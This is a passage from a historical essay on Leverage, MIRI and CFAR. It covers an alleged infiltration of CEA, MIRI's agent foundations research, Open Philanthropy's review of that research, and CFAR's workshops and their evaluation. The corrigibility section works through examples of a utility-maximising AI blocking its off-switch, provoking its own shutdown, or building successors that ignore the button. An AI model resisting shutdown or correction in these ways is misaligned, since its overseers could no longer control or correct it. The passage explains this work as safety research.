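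Leverage also used events to recruit. The "basic facts" post accused it of sending staff to events with lists of people to approach, discussing individuals in private chat channels and spreading negative information about rival employers. Hesketh-Rowe confirmed the lists and the channels, which she considered normal recruitment. She said that spreading rumours was not Leverage's policy, though its staff naturally had opinions about other organisations. Recruiting from a list is more awkward for an employer that has helped to run the conference as a service to the whole movement, though many employers do bring lists of candidates to conferences.

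Leverage was also accused of mapping the minds of many prospective staff and donors through charting, its method of drawing a person's beliefs, goals and actions as boxes and arrows. Anders replied that people had asked for these sessions, usually watched and corrected the diagrams, and were protected by strict privacy rules. He said Leverage stopped making full maps in 2015. Consent means less when the person hopes for a job, as the second Pareto applicant had pointed out about the interviews.

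Living together also affected trust. Soon after Alterman moved in, he found a tall man with "crazy hair" in the kitchen late at night, drinking milk from the carton. He later heard that the man was a famous and very rich technology founder who had stayed over. Alterman told Laurenson that the encounter made him less likely to think Leverage was deluded. James Dama, a physicist whom Leverage began recruiting in 2016, met a member of PayPal's early circle at a workshop and concluded that the organisation had serious connections. Anders says visitors included the activist Aaron Swartz and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Such guests were good evidence that Leverage knew influential people but much weaker evidence about its psychological research, since a visitor may know no more about the research than the person who is impressed to meet him.

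Colleagues often dated, and open relationships were common at Leverage, including among its leaders. Crotteau and Dama dated other colleagues for most of their time there and married each other in 2024, one of several marriages to come out of the group. But these relationships also made ordinary decisions harder to trust. Many former members told Laurenson they believed that Anders's relationships influenced who received the organisation's resources. Their accounts are not evidence of how he made decisions, but such a belief can damage a workplace even if it is wrong.

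All this made it harder to leave. Many members lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and foreign employees needed their jobs to keep their visas. Someone who resigned could lose a salary, a home and the right to stay in the country, and might also be leaving a partner and most of their friends. One person in the wider community told Laurenson that many people "dropped off the face of the Earth" when they joined. Those who had lost touch with old friends had fewer people to ask for advice about leaving or for a place to stay.

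The pressure varied from person to person. According to Anders, by August 2018 new employees usually lived in the main building for only a few months, and fewer than a third of the staff lived there. A former Paradigm employee who had spent a lot of time in the building recalled having mostly outside friends and thought the experience had done more good than harm.

People associated with Leverage could also face social disapproval. Hesketh-Rowe wrote that she knew people who had praised Leverage on the EA Forum and "been given grief for it". While deciding whether to work there, she asked a friend for career advice but avoided mentioning Leverage because she expected an unpleasant conversation. Avoiding the subject might leave members with less outside criticism when they most needed it, and critics with fewer accounts from people who had found the work valuable.

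### The alleged takeover of CEA

Oliver Habryka interned at Leverage and worked at CEA in the mid-2010s. He has alleged that Leverage placed "spies" in other organisations, lied about it and tried to take over CEA. In an EA Forum comment, he wrote that the takeover had "approximately succeeded" because Leverage had got its people appointed chief executive and second-in-command. After Laurenson's article appeared in 2026, he said nearly everything in it was literally true but criticised it for leaving this out.

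Some of the public record fits his account. CEA confirms that a few people worked on projects for both organisations at the same time. Alterman lived in Leverage's building while CEA employed him. Hesketh-Rowe ran CEA in 2018 and took a job at Leverage the next year, and Kerry Vaughan, a senior manager at CEA, also later worked for Leverage. CEA would have been easy to influence. It had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019, and it admits that its board did not always give them enough guidance.

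The same facts also fit a less sinister explanation, in which people who liked Leverage's ideas worked for CEA and later changed jobs. Hesketh-Rowe was an effective altruism volunteer and group leader before she joined CEA's staff. She says she chose Leverage after leaving CEA and after at least five months of discussion and research. A later move to Leverage does not show that Leverage arranged the earlier job at CEA. There is no public evidence of secret instructions or an undisclosed duty to report back, either of which would support Habryka's charge much more strongly.

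Habryka was well placed to see much of what happened, but he has since changed his mind about who made decisions at CEA. After a later conversation with Will MacAskill, CEA's co-founder and former chief executive, he concluded that MacAskill had been behind many choices he had blamed on two other managers. This correction shows how hard it was, even for an employee, to tell who was in control. He did not withdraw the allegation about Leverage.

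Neither organisation appears to have answered the takeover charge directly. CEA says only that its joint work with Leverage caused "significant disagreement" among its staff. CEA's list of its mistakes does not include an attempted takeover, but the list deals mostly with harm to people outside the charity, so the omission means little. Vaughan has complained in general terms that unfounded rumours about Leverage were common. In 2019 Hesketh-Rowe conceded on Leverage's behalf that it had been "too adversarial" towards neighbouring organisations, but this was far from an admission of infiltration.

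There is therefore good evidence that Leverage had influence within CEA, but the claim that it planned a covert takeover relies mainly on Habryka's account. As CEA's staff and leaders changed, it decided not to work with Leverage again, and it says it has not done so since 2018. In 2019, Leverage and Paradigm promised not to run any more projects to build the effective altruism movement.

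## 2013–2020: MIRI's research and its results

### Why MIRI began with idealised agents

After changing its name in 2013, MIRI worked mostly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for an idealised agent to reason, decide and accept correction. An idealised agent has unlimited computing power, or far more than any real machine, so researchers can study what it should do before anyone knows how to build it.

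MIRI did not expect real AI systems to resemble these models. Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015, explained the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The researchers imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for steps they still could not carry out. A lack of computing power could not explain those failures, so some basic idea had to be missing.

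In *2018 Update* (2018), Soares called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", meaning making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you add eight to infinity, but later mathematicians developed clear concepts that any student can now learn. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "aiming" an AI at a goal. He also feared that engineers could build a powerful AI by trial and error without resolving that confusion. Evolution produced human intelligence that way, and humans then invented birth control, which defeats the reproductive "purpose" evolution had selected them for.

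This is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show which problems to study. Soares admitted that the choice depended on mathematical intuition, which he found very hard to pass on to outsiders. In an email that he published with his comments, Yudkowsky described the order of work. Researchers would first recognise that a problem existed, then solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that worked with real machine learning. He expected much of the benefit to come from the first step, because people who know about a problem are more likely to avoid it.

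MIRI's week-long workshops brought outside mathematicians together with its few researchers. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on research he had begun with Marcello Herreshoff. They had substantially refined it with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at the November 2012 workshop, and again at another in April 2013. According to Timelines Wiki, by 2015 MIRI was holding separate workshops on decision theory, on uncertainty about mathematics and on how agents can reason about more capable successors. MIRI credited its later workshops for computer scientists, among other programmes, with a good number of hires at MIRI and elsewhere, and said its summer fellows programme played a similar role for mathematicians.

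In MIRI's first research agenda, published in 2014, Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein set out the main problems to be solved. Three of them show what the method could and could not achieve.

### Trusting a successor

The first problem was the institute's old question of how a machine could rewrite itself and keep its goals. Suppose that agent A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It is considering whether to build B, a more capable successor that follows the same rule. A can't check all of B's future actions in advance, so it has to approve B in general by proving this:

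If B proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

When both agents reason from the same axioms, A is in effect trying to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, stands in the way. Write □P for "the system can prove P". The theorem applies to any system that can express ordinary arithmetic:

If the system can prove "□P → P", then it can prove P.

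The seemingly reasonable statement "□P → P" means "if the system can prove P, then P is true". Suppose P is "this action is safe", for an action that nobody has checked. If the system accepts "□P → P", then by Löb's theorem it can already prove that the action is safe. A system that accepted "□P → P" for every P could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless. A therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

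An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor will need a still weaker one, so each generation loses some reasoning power. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to the hoped-for pattern of agents repeating like tiles on a floor.

A reviewer of a later MIRI paper suggested that the obstacle could easily be avoided by adding enough axioms at the start for any chosen number of generations. Soares agreed that this helped in a sense, but nobody planned to run such agents. He cared about the obstacle because it showed that the best available models of reasoning failed when a reasoner thought about itself. Another reviewer doubted that the obstacle would matter for machines that use probabilities instead of proofs, since people mostly trust their own thinking without proving it sound. Soares thought this was probably right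 and wanted a theory that explained why.

Löb's theorem also turned out to be useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so "□P → P" holds. Löb's theorem then gives P, so both cooperate. Andrew Critch, a founder of CFAR who also worked at MIRI, extended the argument to programs with limited time and memory. MIRI belatedly announced his paper in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

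### Accepting an off-switch

MIRI released a paper on the second problem in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), and its authors presented it at a conference workshop three months later. In the paper, *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. An agent that maximises a utility function can usually score more by staying on, so it has a reason to resist, even if it understands that its makers gave it the wrong goals.

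They rejected two obvious remedies. The first was to subtract points for deceiving people or blocking the switch, but the agent would still gain by influencing people in ways its definition of deception did not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator. The second was to leave the agent uncertain about its goals so that it could learn them from people. But if its makers told it to learn what gives people the most inner satisfaction, it might investigate which drugs work best and resist attempts to stop it from handing them out.

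The paper then considers an agent with a shutdown button. A satisfactory utility function should make the agent:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press it or cause anyone else to;
4. build new machines or successors only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A small example shows why the second and third requirements easily conflict. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for normal work and loses 1 point if it blocks its shutdown button, and there is a 40 percent chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth only 2 points, leaving the button alone gives an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. Blocking it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent would rather be off, and it might do harm on purpose so that people press the button.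 Only if both outcomes are worth the same does it have no reason to interfere either way.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher and co-author of *Corrigibility*, had already proposed to keep them equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives extra points when it shuts down, which the formula recalculates for every action it might take:

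extra points = expected value of normal work if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

This makes the agent shut down when told to, since nothing it does after the button is pressed can change the extra points. It also won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance of a press. But the same indifference means it won't give up points to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the shutdown command saves 0.1 points of effort. Normal work is then worth 10.1 points, and the formula makes shutdown worth 10.1 as well, even if the machinery would keep running after the button is pressed and cause enormous damage. The agent leaves the command out, so the proposal fails the fourth requirement.

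Another failure involves a coin toss that is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal work is worth 10 points when nobody presses it, and the formula gives the agent 10 points for tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they went badly. If it could not reach its own button, it might commit to doing something destructive after a bad result so that people would press the button.

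Soares and colleagues thought that a better mathematical treatment of "what would happen if" might solve the coin problem. The problem with new machines looked harder, because it came from the compensation itself. They also had no good definition of a safe shutdown. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, or might need to stay active for days to take it down. They concluded that the shutdown problem was still open and that its solution would probably look nothing like their model. Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original proposal had "completely failed to work" but was progress, because people now had a definite problem to solve instead of a joke about who would hold the off-switch.

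### Probabilities for unproved statements

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who has not calculated the digit should give about a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. But if it is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory therefore assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. No real machine does, and a machine that has to predict other programs, or its own successors, will often lack the time to run them.

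Their solution is an imaginary stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of a share is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow process, such as the work of a community of mathematicians, adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders are computer programs that buy or sell shares based on the prices.

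A set of prices meets the "logical induction criterion" if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. The two technical terms have exact meanings:

- A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses do. The paper works out the trader's net worth on every day and for every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems proved so far still allow.

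Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked no more than $5. Every share is then worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents on each one it buys. After 100 days it is $50 ahead, and its profit can keep growing without limit. These prices fail the criterion, and the reasoner would have to raise the price towards $1 to satisfy it.

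The criterion also applies to statements that nobody can ever prove. If two such statements are priced at 20 and 30 cents, and mathematicians prove that at least one of them is true, a trader who has bought ten shares of each for a total of $5 holds shares worth at least $10, although nobody knows which ten will pay. The reasoner can avoid being exploited only if its prices are consistent with the logical connections between statements. The traders' computing time must be limited because a trader that knew every answer in advance could beat any reasoner that did not.

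Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and finds prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. Traders must respond smoothly to price changes because some statements refer to the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at that price, no price would be stable.

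They then derived many other properties from this one criterion. The probabilities become consistent in the long run. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent. It can also learn to give high probability to a whole family of theorems long before anyone proves them individually, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust the unproved claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan. The reasoner learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of confidence in one's own reasoning for an agent that relies on proofs.

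The paper lists 17 desirable properties, some of which can't be combined, and the algorithm satisfies 12 of them. It is far too slow to use, gives poor guarantees about how soon its probabilities become good, and has no way of selecting which questions are worth working on. The paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Open Philanthropy's review

Few people outside MIRI had the background to judge this work, and fewer still had followed the reasons for it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy therefore arranged an unusually thorough review before deciding on its first grant. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI chose five recent results, favouring those by newer staff. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers of papers.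 Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The review ended with a day-long meeting of the staff and advisers.

They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda was less likely to reduce the risks from AI than other research they might fund. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large artificial neural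 networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

The review did not cover *Corrigibility*. Four of the five results reviewed were about uncertainty in mathematics, and the other was about self-reference. One of the five was logical induction, which MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

Before seeing the reviews, Soares had predicted that most would be lukewarm. He gave one paper a 60 percent chance of being rated "meh" by an outside reviewer, and 20 percent each for "good" and "bad". MIRI had also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it left Open Philanthropy without an obvious way to confirm real progress. One of Soares's predictions was wrong. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result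 of a paper on delayed feedback incorrect, but a reviewer found several gaps in its main proof. The reviewer suspected that the gaps could be repaired with considerable effort, and MIRI published clarifications.

Soares thought most of the disagreement was about two questions. One was how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The other was whether basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. He thought safety would be harder to achieve without that understanding than the advisers did, and he was more hopeful that basic research could make a difference. One adviser preferred research on known faults in existing systems, such as the way a popular learning method consistently overestimated how good its options were. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's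 help.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant so far. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its assessment, since MIRI had worked on the subject for years when hardly anyone else did. It wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values in depth as early as 2001. Part of the money was a reward for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

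Open Philanthropy made the much larger grant of 2017 in large part because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

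### The private research and its end

While the 2017 grant was being decided, MIRI was already shifting its main effort to ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares for research that would use software as well as mathematics. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time to reduce errors, and the finished systems are hard to understand. MIRI hoped to develop a different basis for AI that people could understand from the start. Its programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic, and in 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer.

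In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep results inside the organisation unless they specifically decided to release them. Like the staff who had spoken to Karnofsky in 2011, he worried about helping others to build unsafe AI. He thought it would be harmless to publish a discovery like interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that makes calculations more reliable but not faster. But MIRI might instead discover something like probability theory, which helped researchers to invent modern machine learning, and Soares didn't think he could tell in advance which kind it would find.

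He also argued that secrecy would speed up the work. Researchers had reported avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and thinking more freely in closed meetings. They would also save the time spent explaining half-finished ideas, which few outsiders had found useful. He expected substantial drawbacks, as MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism. The effects on funding and criticism were serious, given the trouble Open Philanthropy had gone to in judging published papers. Soares was still optimistic, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

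Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for the project to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others began new experiments. MIRI deserves credit for stating the failure plainly, but because the technical work was private, other researchers could not tell which of Soares's explanations was right or learn what to avoid.

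Meanwhile, MIRI had continued its public research on agent foundations. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when none of the possibilities under consideration is exactly true. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, mostly with existing machine learning methods. MIRI said its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

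### Later work on the same problems

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. This supports the reviewer who doubted that the obstacle would matter for such machines, though these first results came 12 years after Armstrong's observation.

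Philosophers and computer scientists have also taken up the shutdown problem. Later analysis confirmed that indifference removes an agent's incentive to control the button but doesn't make the agent fully corrigible. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes abandoning the third requirement and giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control and could reach its own switch, it would turn itself off before doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, but the paper argues that this danger is less serious than it looks.

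*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the 2015 results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, without unusual assumptions about agents. Their simplicity does not count against MIRI's work, since Yudkowsky had said that the most useful ideas in AI safety would seem simple once stated. But because the results follow from maximising expected utility, they apply to a real system only to the extent that it behaves like a utility maximiser.

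Logical induction has remained a tool for theory. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using it, and said he had never expected them to. It mattered to him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory, even an impractical one, of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. In 2020 Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, drew on logical induction for an essay on how rational beliefs should change.

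## 2012–2019: CFAR's workshops and the evidence on them

Outsiders could check CFAR's work more easily than MIRI's, because a year after a workshop CFAR could ask the people who had paid to attend whether anything had changed. Most of the answers were encouraging, but they were mainly about how participants felt and worked, with little about how well they reasoned.

### Four days at a retreat

Galef (2013), in *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, advertised three four-day workshops at a retreat near San Francisco. The price was $3,900 with meals and a bed, or $3,400 for people who skipped the fourth day. CFAR offered scholarships, and a full refund to anyone who felt the workshop had not been worth it. For the first three days, participants had six hours of classes a day in groups of four to six, which the instructors reshuffled several times. On the fourth day, instructors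 helped them plan how to use the material at home. Staff then held one-to-one follow-up sessions with participants over six weeks.

Early workshops had about 25 participants. By 2017, most had around 32 and a few had as many as 60, according to Timelines Wiki. It counts seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015.

CFAR's *Sample schedule* describes its recent workshops. On the first evening, participants list "bugs", problems in their own lives that they want to solve, and they practise on these for the rest of the workshop. Classes run from nine until dinner at about 6:20, with a long lunch break, and activities follow in the evening. In one of these activities, which CFAR also taught in 2013, participants test their fears by doing something uncomfortable, such as singing in public or asking a stranger for a favour.

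The instructors were mostly CFAR's own staff. They tested new classes on each other and on volunteers, and dropped those that helped only the person who invented them. Galef credits this habit to Anna Salamon, who wanted to hold the first workshops within six weeks. Galef thought that was impossible but deferred to Salamon because she had more experience.

The workshops only partly fit the press's description of them as training in cold logic. In January 2016 the *New York Times* published Jennifer Kahn's article on CFAR, "The Happiness Code", under a headline about self-improvement through "cold, hard rationality". Four months later *Vice* said that CFAR taught people to think more like computers. But Galef advertised training in both intuitive and analytical thinking, and CFAR now opens its workshops by rejecting *Star Trek*'s unemotional Mr Spock as a model of rationality.

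### Four techniques

In goal factoring, a person takes an activity they are unsure about, lists every aim it serves, and asks whether something else would meet each aim better. Suppose a woman dreads her evening Spanish class. She goes because she wants to talk to her husband's parents, get out of the house and see a friend who also attends. A weekly phone call to the parents and a dinner out with the friend might meet all three aims. Before quitting the class, she imagines having already quit. If she feels regret, she has probably left an aim off the list. Leverage also taught a version of the technique, though CFAR's staff say theirs had a separate origin.

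CFAR acknowledges that its trigger-action plans come from psychological research on "implementation intentions". For example, a man who keeps forgetting his medicine picks something he already does every morning, such as switching on the kettle. He decides to take his pill whenever he switches it on, and rehearses the sequence a few times in his head. The trigger has to be something he can't miss, so "when I switch on the kettle" works better than "in the morning". In a 2005 study by Powers, Koestner and Topciu, people who felt driven to meet others' extreme expectations benefited less from the method.

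CFAR's name for imagining a plan's failure is "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. The planner:

1. imagines that the plan has already failed;
2. notices which explanation comes to mind most easily;
3. changes the plan to prevent that failure;
4. repeats the exercise until a failure would be a real surprise.

One commenter on Galef's post had been sleeping well only one or two nights a week. He was evidently Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, since he mentioned sending nearly all of MIRI's staff to a workshop. In a follow-up session, he and Salamon discussed what might disrupt his bedtime routine. He might work late and feel too tired to walk home, so he resolved never to stay out after 12:30 and asked other people to send him home if they saw him out later. He left a jacket at the office in case the walk was cold. He also worked out that a good night's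 sleep was worth the price of a taxi, and practised calling one. He reported that he now slept well almost every night.

Double crux is a way for two people to handle a disagreement by finding a "crux" they share and investigating it together. A crux is a reason so important to someone's belief that they would change their mind if it turned out to be false. If a couple disagree about buying a car, they might find that their disagreement depends on whether they would use it more than twice a week. They can then rent one for a month to find out. The method is harder to use when an opinion rests on many weaker reasons, because losing any one of them would not change it. At the end of 2016 Galef stepped down as CFAR's president to start a small project that would lead such conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and universities.

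### What participants reported a year later

CFAR's main study of its results, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, covers workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. It compares surveys that participants completed about a week before their workshop and about a year after it. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 (69 percent) answered the second. Their average age was about 27.

Keys, a CFAR research associate, measured well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity, using established psychological questionnaires where he could. He expressed each change as a fraction of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied before the workshop. Satisfaction with life as a whole rose by 0.17 standard deviations. A rise of that size would move a person from the exact middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. These are some of the other results:

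| Measure | Change in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help, not a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
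| Solving a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Talking with others about one's own biases and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures in Keys's summary improved by a statistically significant amount. If the workshops had had no effect and nothing else had changed, about one would have done so by chance. Participants also said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. They were trying more techniques, and a larger share of the ones they tried worked.

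The study could not show whether participants had become less biased, although reducing bias had been CFAR's original purpose. Keys tested whether participants were overconfident, whether an irrelevant number swayed their estimates and whether the form of a question changed their choices. He gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would improve just by seeing it twice. The resulting groups were too small for him to detect those three biases even before the workshop, let alone a reduction in them.

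The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Of those who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent of those who saw it afterwards. With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than the people in the original research, of whom 14 percent were right.

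### What might have happened anyway

The 2015 study had no control group of similar people who did not attend. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, and its participants became more emotionally stable and more confident that they could solve problems. But as Keys points out, a trial with few people and many measures can easily produce a false positive. The 2015 study found smaller improvements in the same two traits, which makes those improvements more credible. To repeat the trial on a larger scale, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year, which it decided would cost too much.

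Keys therefore looked for other ways to rule out rival explanations. One such explanation was that people who had benefited were more likely to answer the second survey. If those who didn't answer hadn't changed on average, the gain in life satisfaction would fall from 0.17 to about 0.12. For the two most recent workshops, CFAR followed up with people until 88 percent had answered, and the overall improvement was the same as in the full sample. This is good evidence that missing answers didn't create the result.

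Normal improvement with age probably explains little of the change. Conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year in people's twenties, far less than the 0.24 in the study. The gap between the two surveys also varied from about six to eighteen months, and people with a longer gap had not improved more, which counts against slow, steady growth. It does not rule out that people signed up when life was going badly and were back to normal within six months. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether people tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. The five who replied leaned very slightly towards a high point, but all stressed that they were guessing.

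Participants may also have learned which answers CFAR would like. Keys saw this risk in the question about whether they planned for obstacles, since the workshop had taught them to do so. Answers to that question showed one of the largest gains. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, before the workshop and a year later, for an outside view, but those surveys were not complete when he wrote.

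Judging a workshop only by the people who attend can be misleading, as one of Keys's own comparisons shows. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, CFAR alumni believed more strongly than other readers that people can change themselves. But participants in the later study already held this belief more strongly before their workshop than the alumni had in 2013, and it did not grow significantly afterwards. The workshops had probably attracted people who already thought that way rather than persuading them.

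Even a control group that stayed at home could not have shown whether the techniques themselves worked. Keys deliberately counted every way in which a workshop might help, including making a new friend or coming to see oneself as someone who attends such events. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to go, but it leaves open whether a workshop that teaches goal factoring does more than any other absorbing long weekend with interesting people. In 2013 a commenter on Galef's post had proposed that CFAR sell some cheap places without telling buyers whether they would get the real course or one full of "impressive-sounding platitudes", then compare the two groups after six months or a year. Others replied that CFAR would need a large sample, and the proposer admitted that many LessWrong readers might recognise the fake.

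### SPARC, the summer fellows and the Future of Life Institute

Open Philanthropy judged CFAR more by the people it had brought into work on important problems than by its surveys. Open Philanthropy's most striking example was the Future of Life Institute, one of the existential-risk organisations that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. Conversations with CFAR and comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist who also co-founded the institute, led Open Philanthropy to conclude that the workshops had played a significant part in creating it.

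Tegmark's comments are better evidence than CFAR's own opinion, since he knew how the institute began. But he was not a complete outsider, because in July 2015 the institute recommended a grant of $111,757 for CFAR to run a workshop for 45 promising AI students. The founders also already shared an interest in the subject and might have started something similar without CFAR. Open Philanthropy called it only "plausible" that the workshops were effective at this kind of recruitment. It also cited the founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, who credited CFAR with influencing the company's success.

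The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a more direct form of recruitment. CFAR first ran it for MIRI in July 2015, for almost three weeks, and it became a yearly event. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to the program's fifth session. Participants would learn some of CFAR's techniques and MIRI's view of AI risk, then spend several days working on open research questions with MIRI's staff. From February 2018 the two organisations also held shorter workshops for computer scientists, including eight in the first year.

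Open Philanthropy believed that the first summer had succeeded in finding researchers for MIRI. When it decided on its 2016 grant to CFAR, it guessed that this recruiting might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons for the grant, it had finished its largely unfavourable review of MIRI's research and substantially lowered its estimate. Because the value of recruiting depends on the work the recruits go on to do, CFAR's record on AI safety depended partly on MIRI's.

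CFAR also helped to run SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted high school students, which by 2013 lasted nearly two weeks. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy granted $304,000 over two years for the camp, and in July it set aside another $120,000 for a European version. Ten instructors would teach about twenty students at the European camp for eight days, at roughly $6,000 per student. That camp became a separate organisation in 2019. Camps like these are especially hard to assess because the students are years away from a career, and many gifted teenagers would probably do well later anyway.

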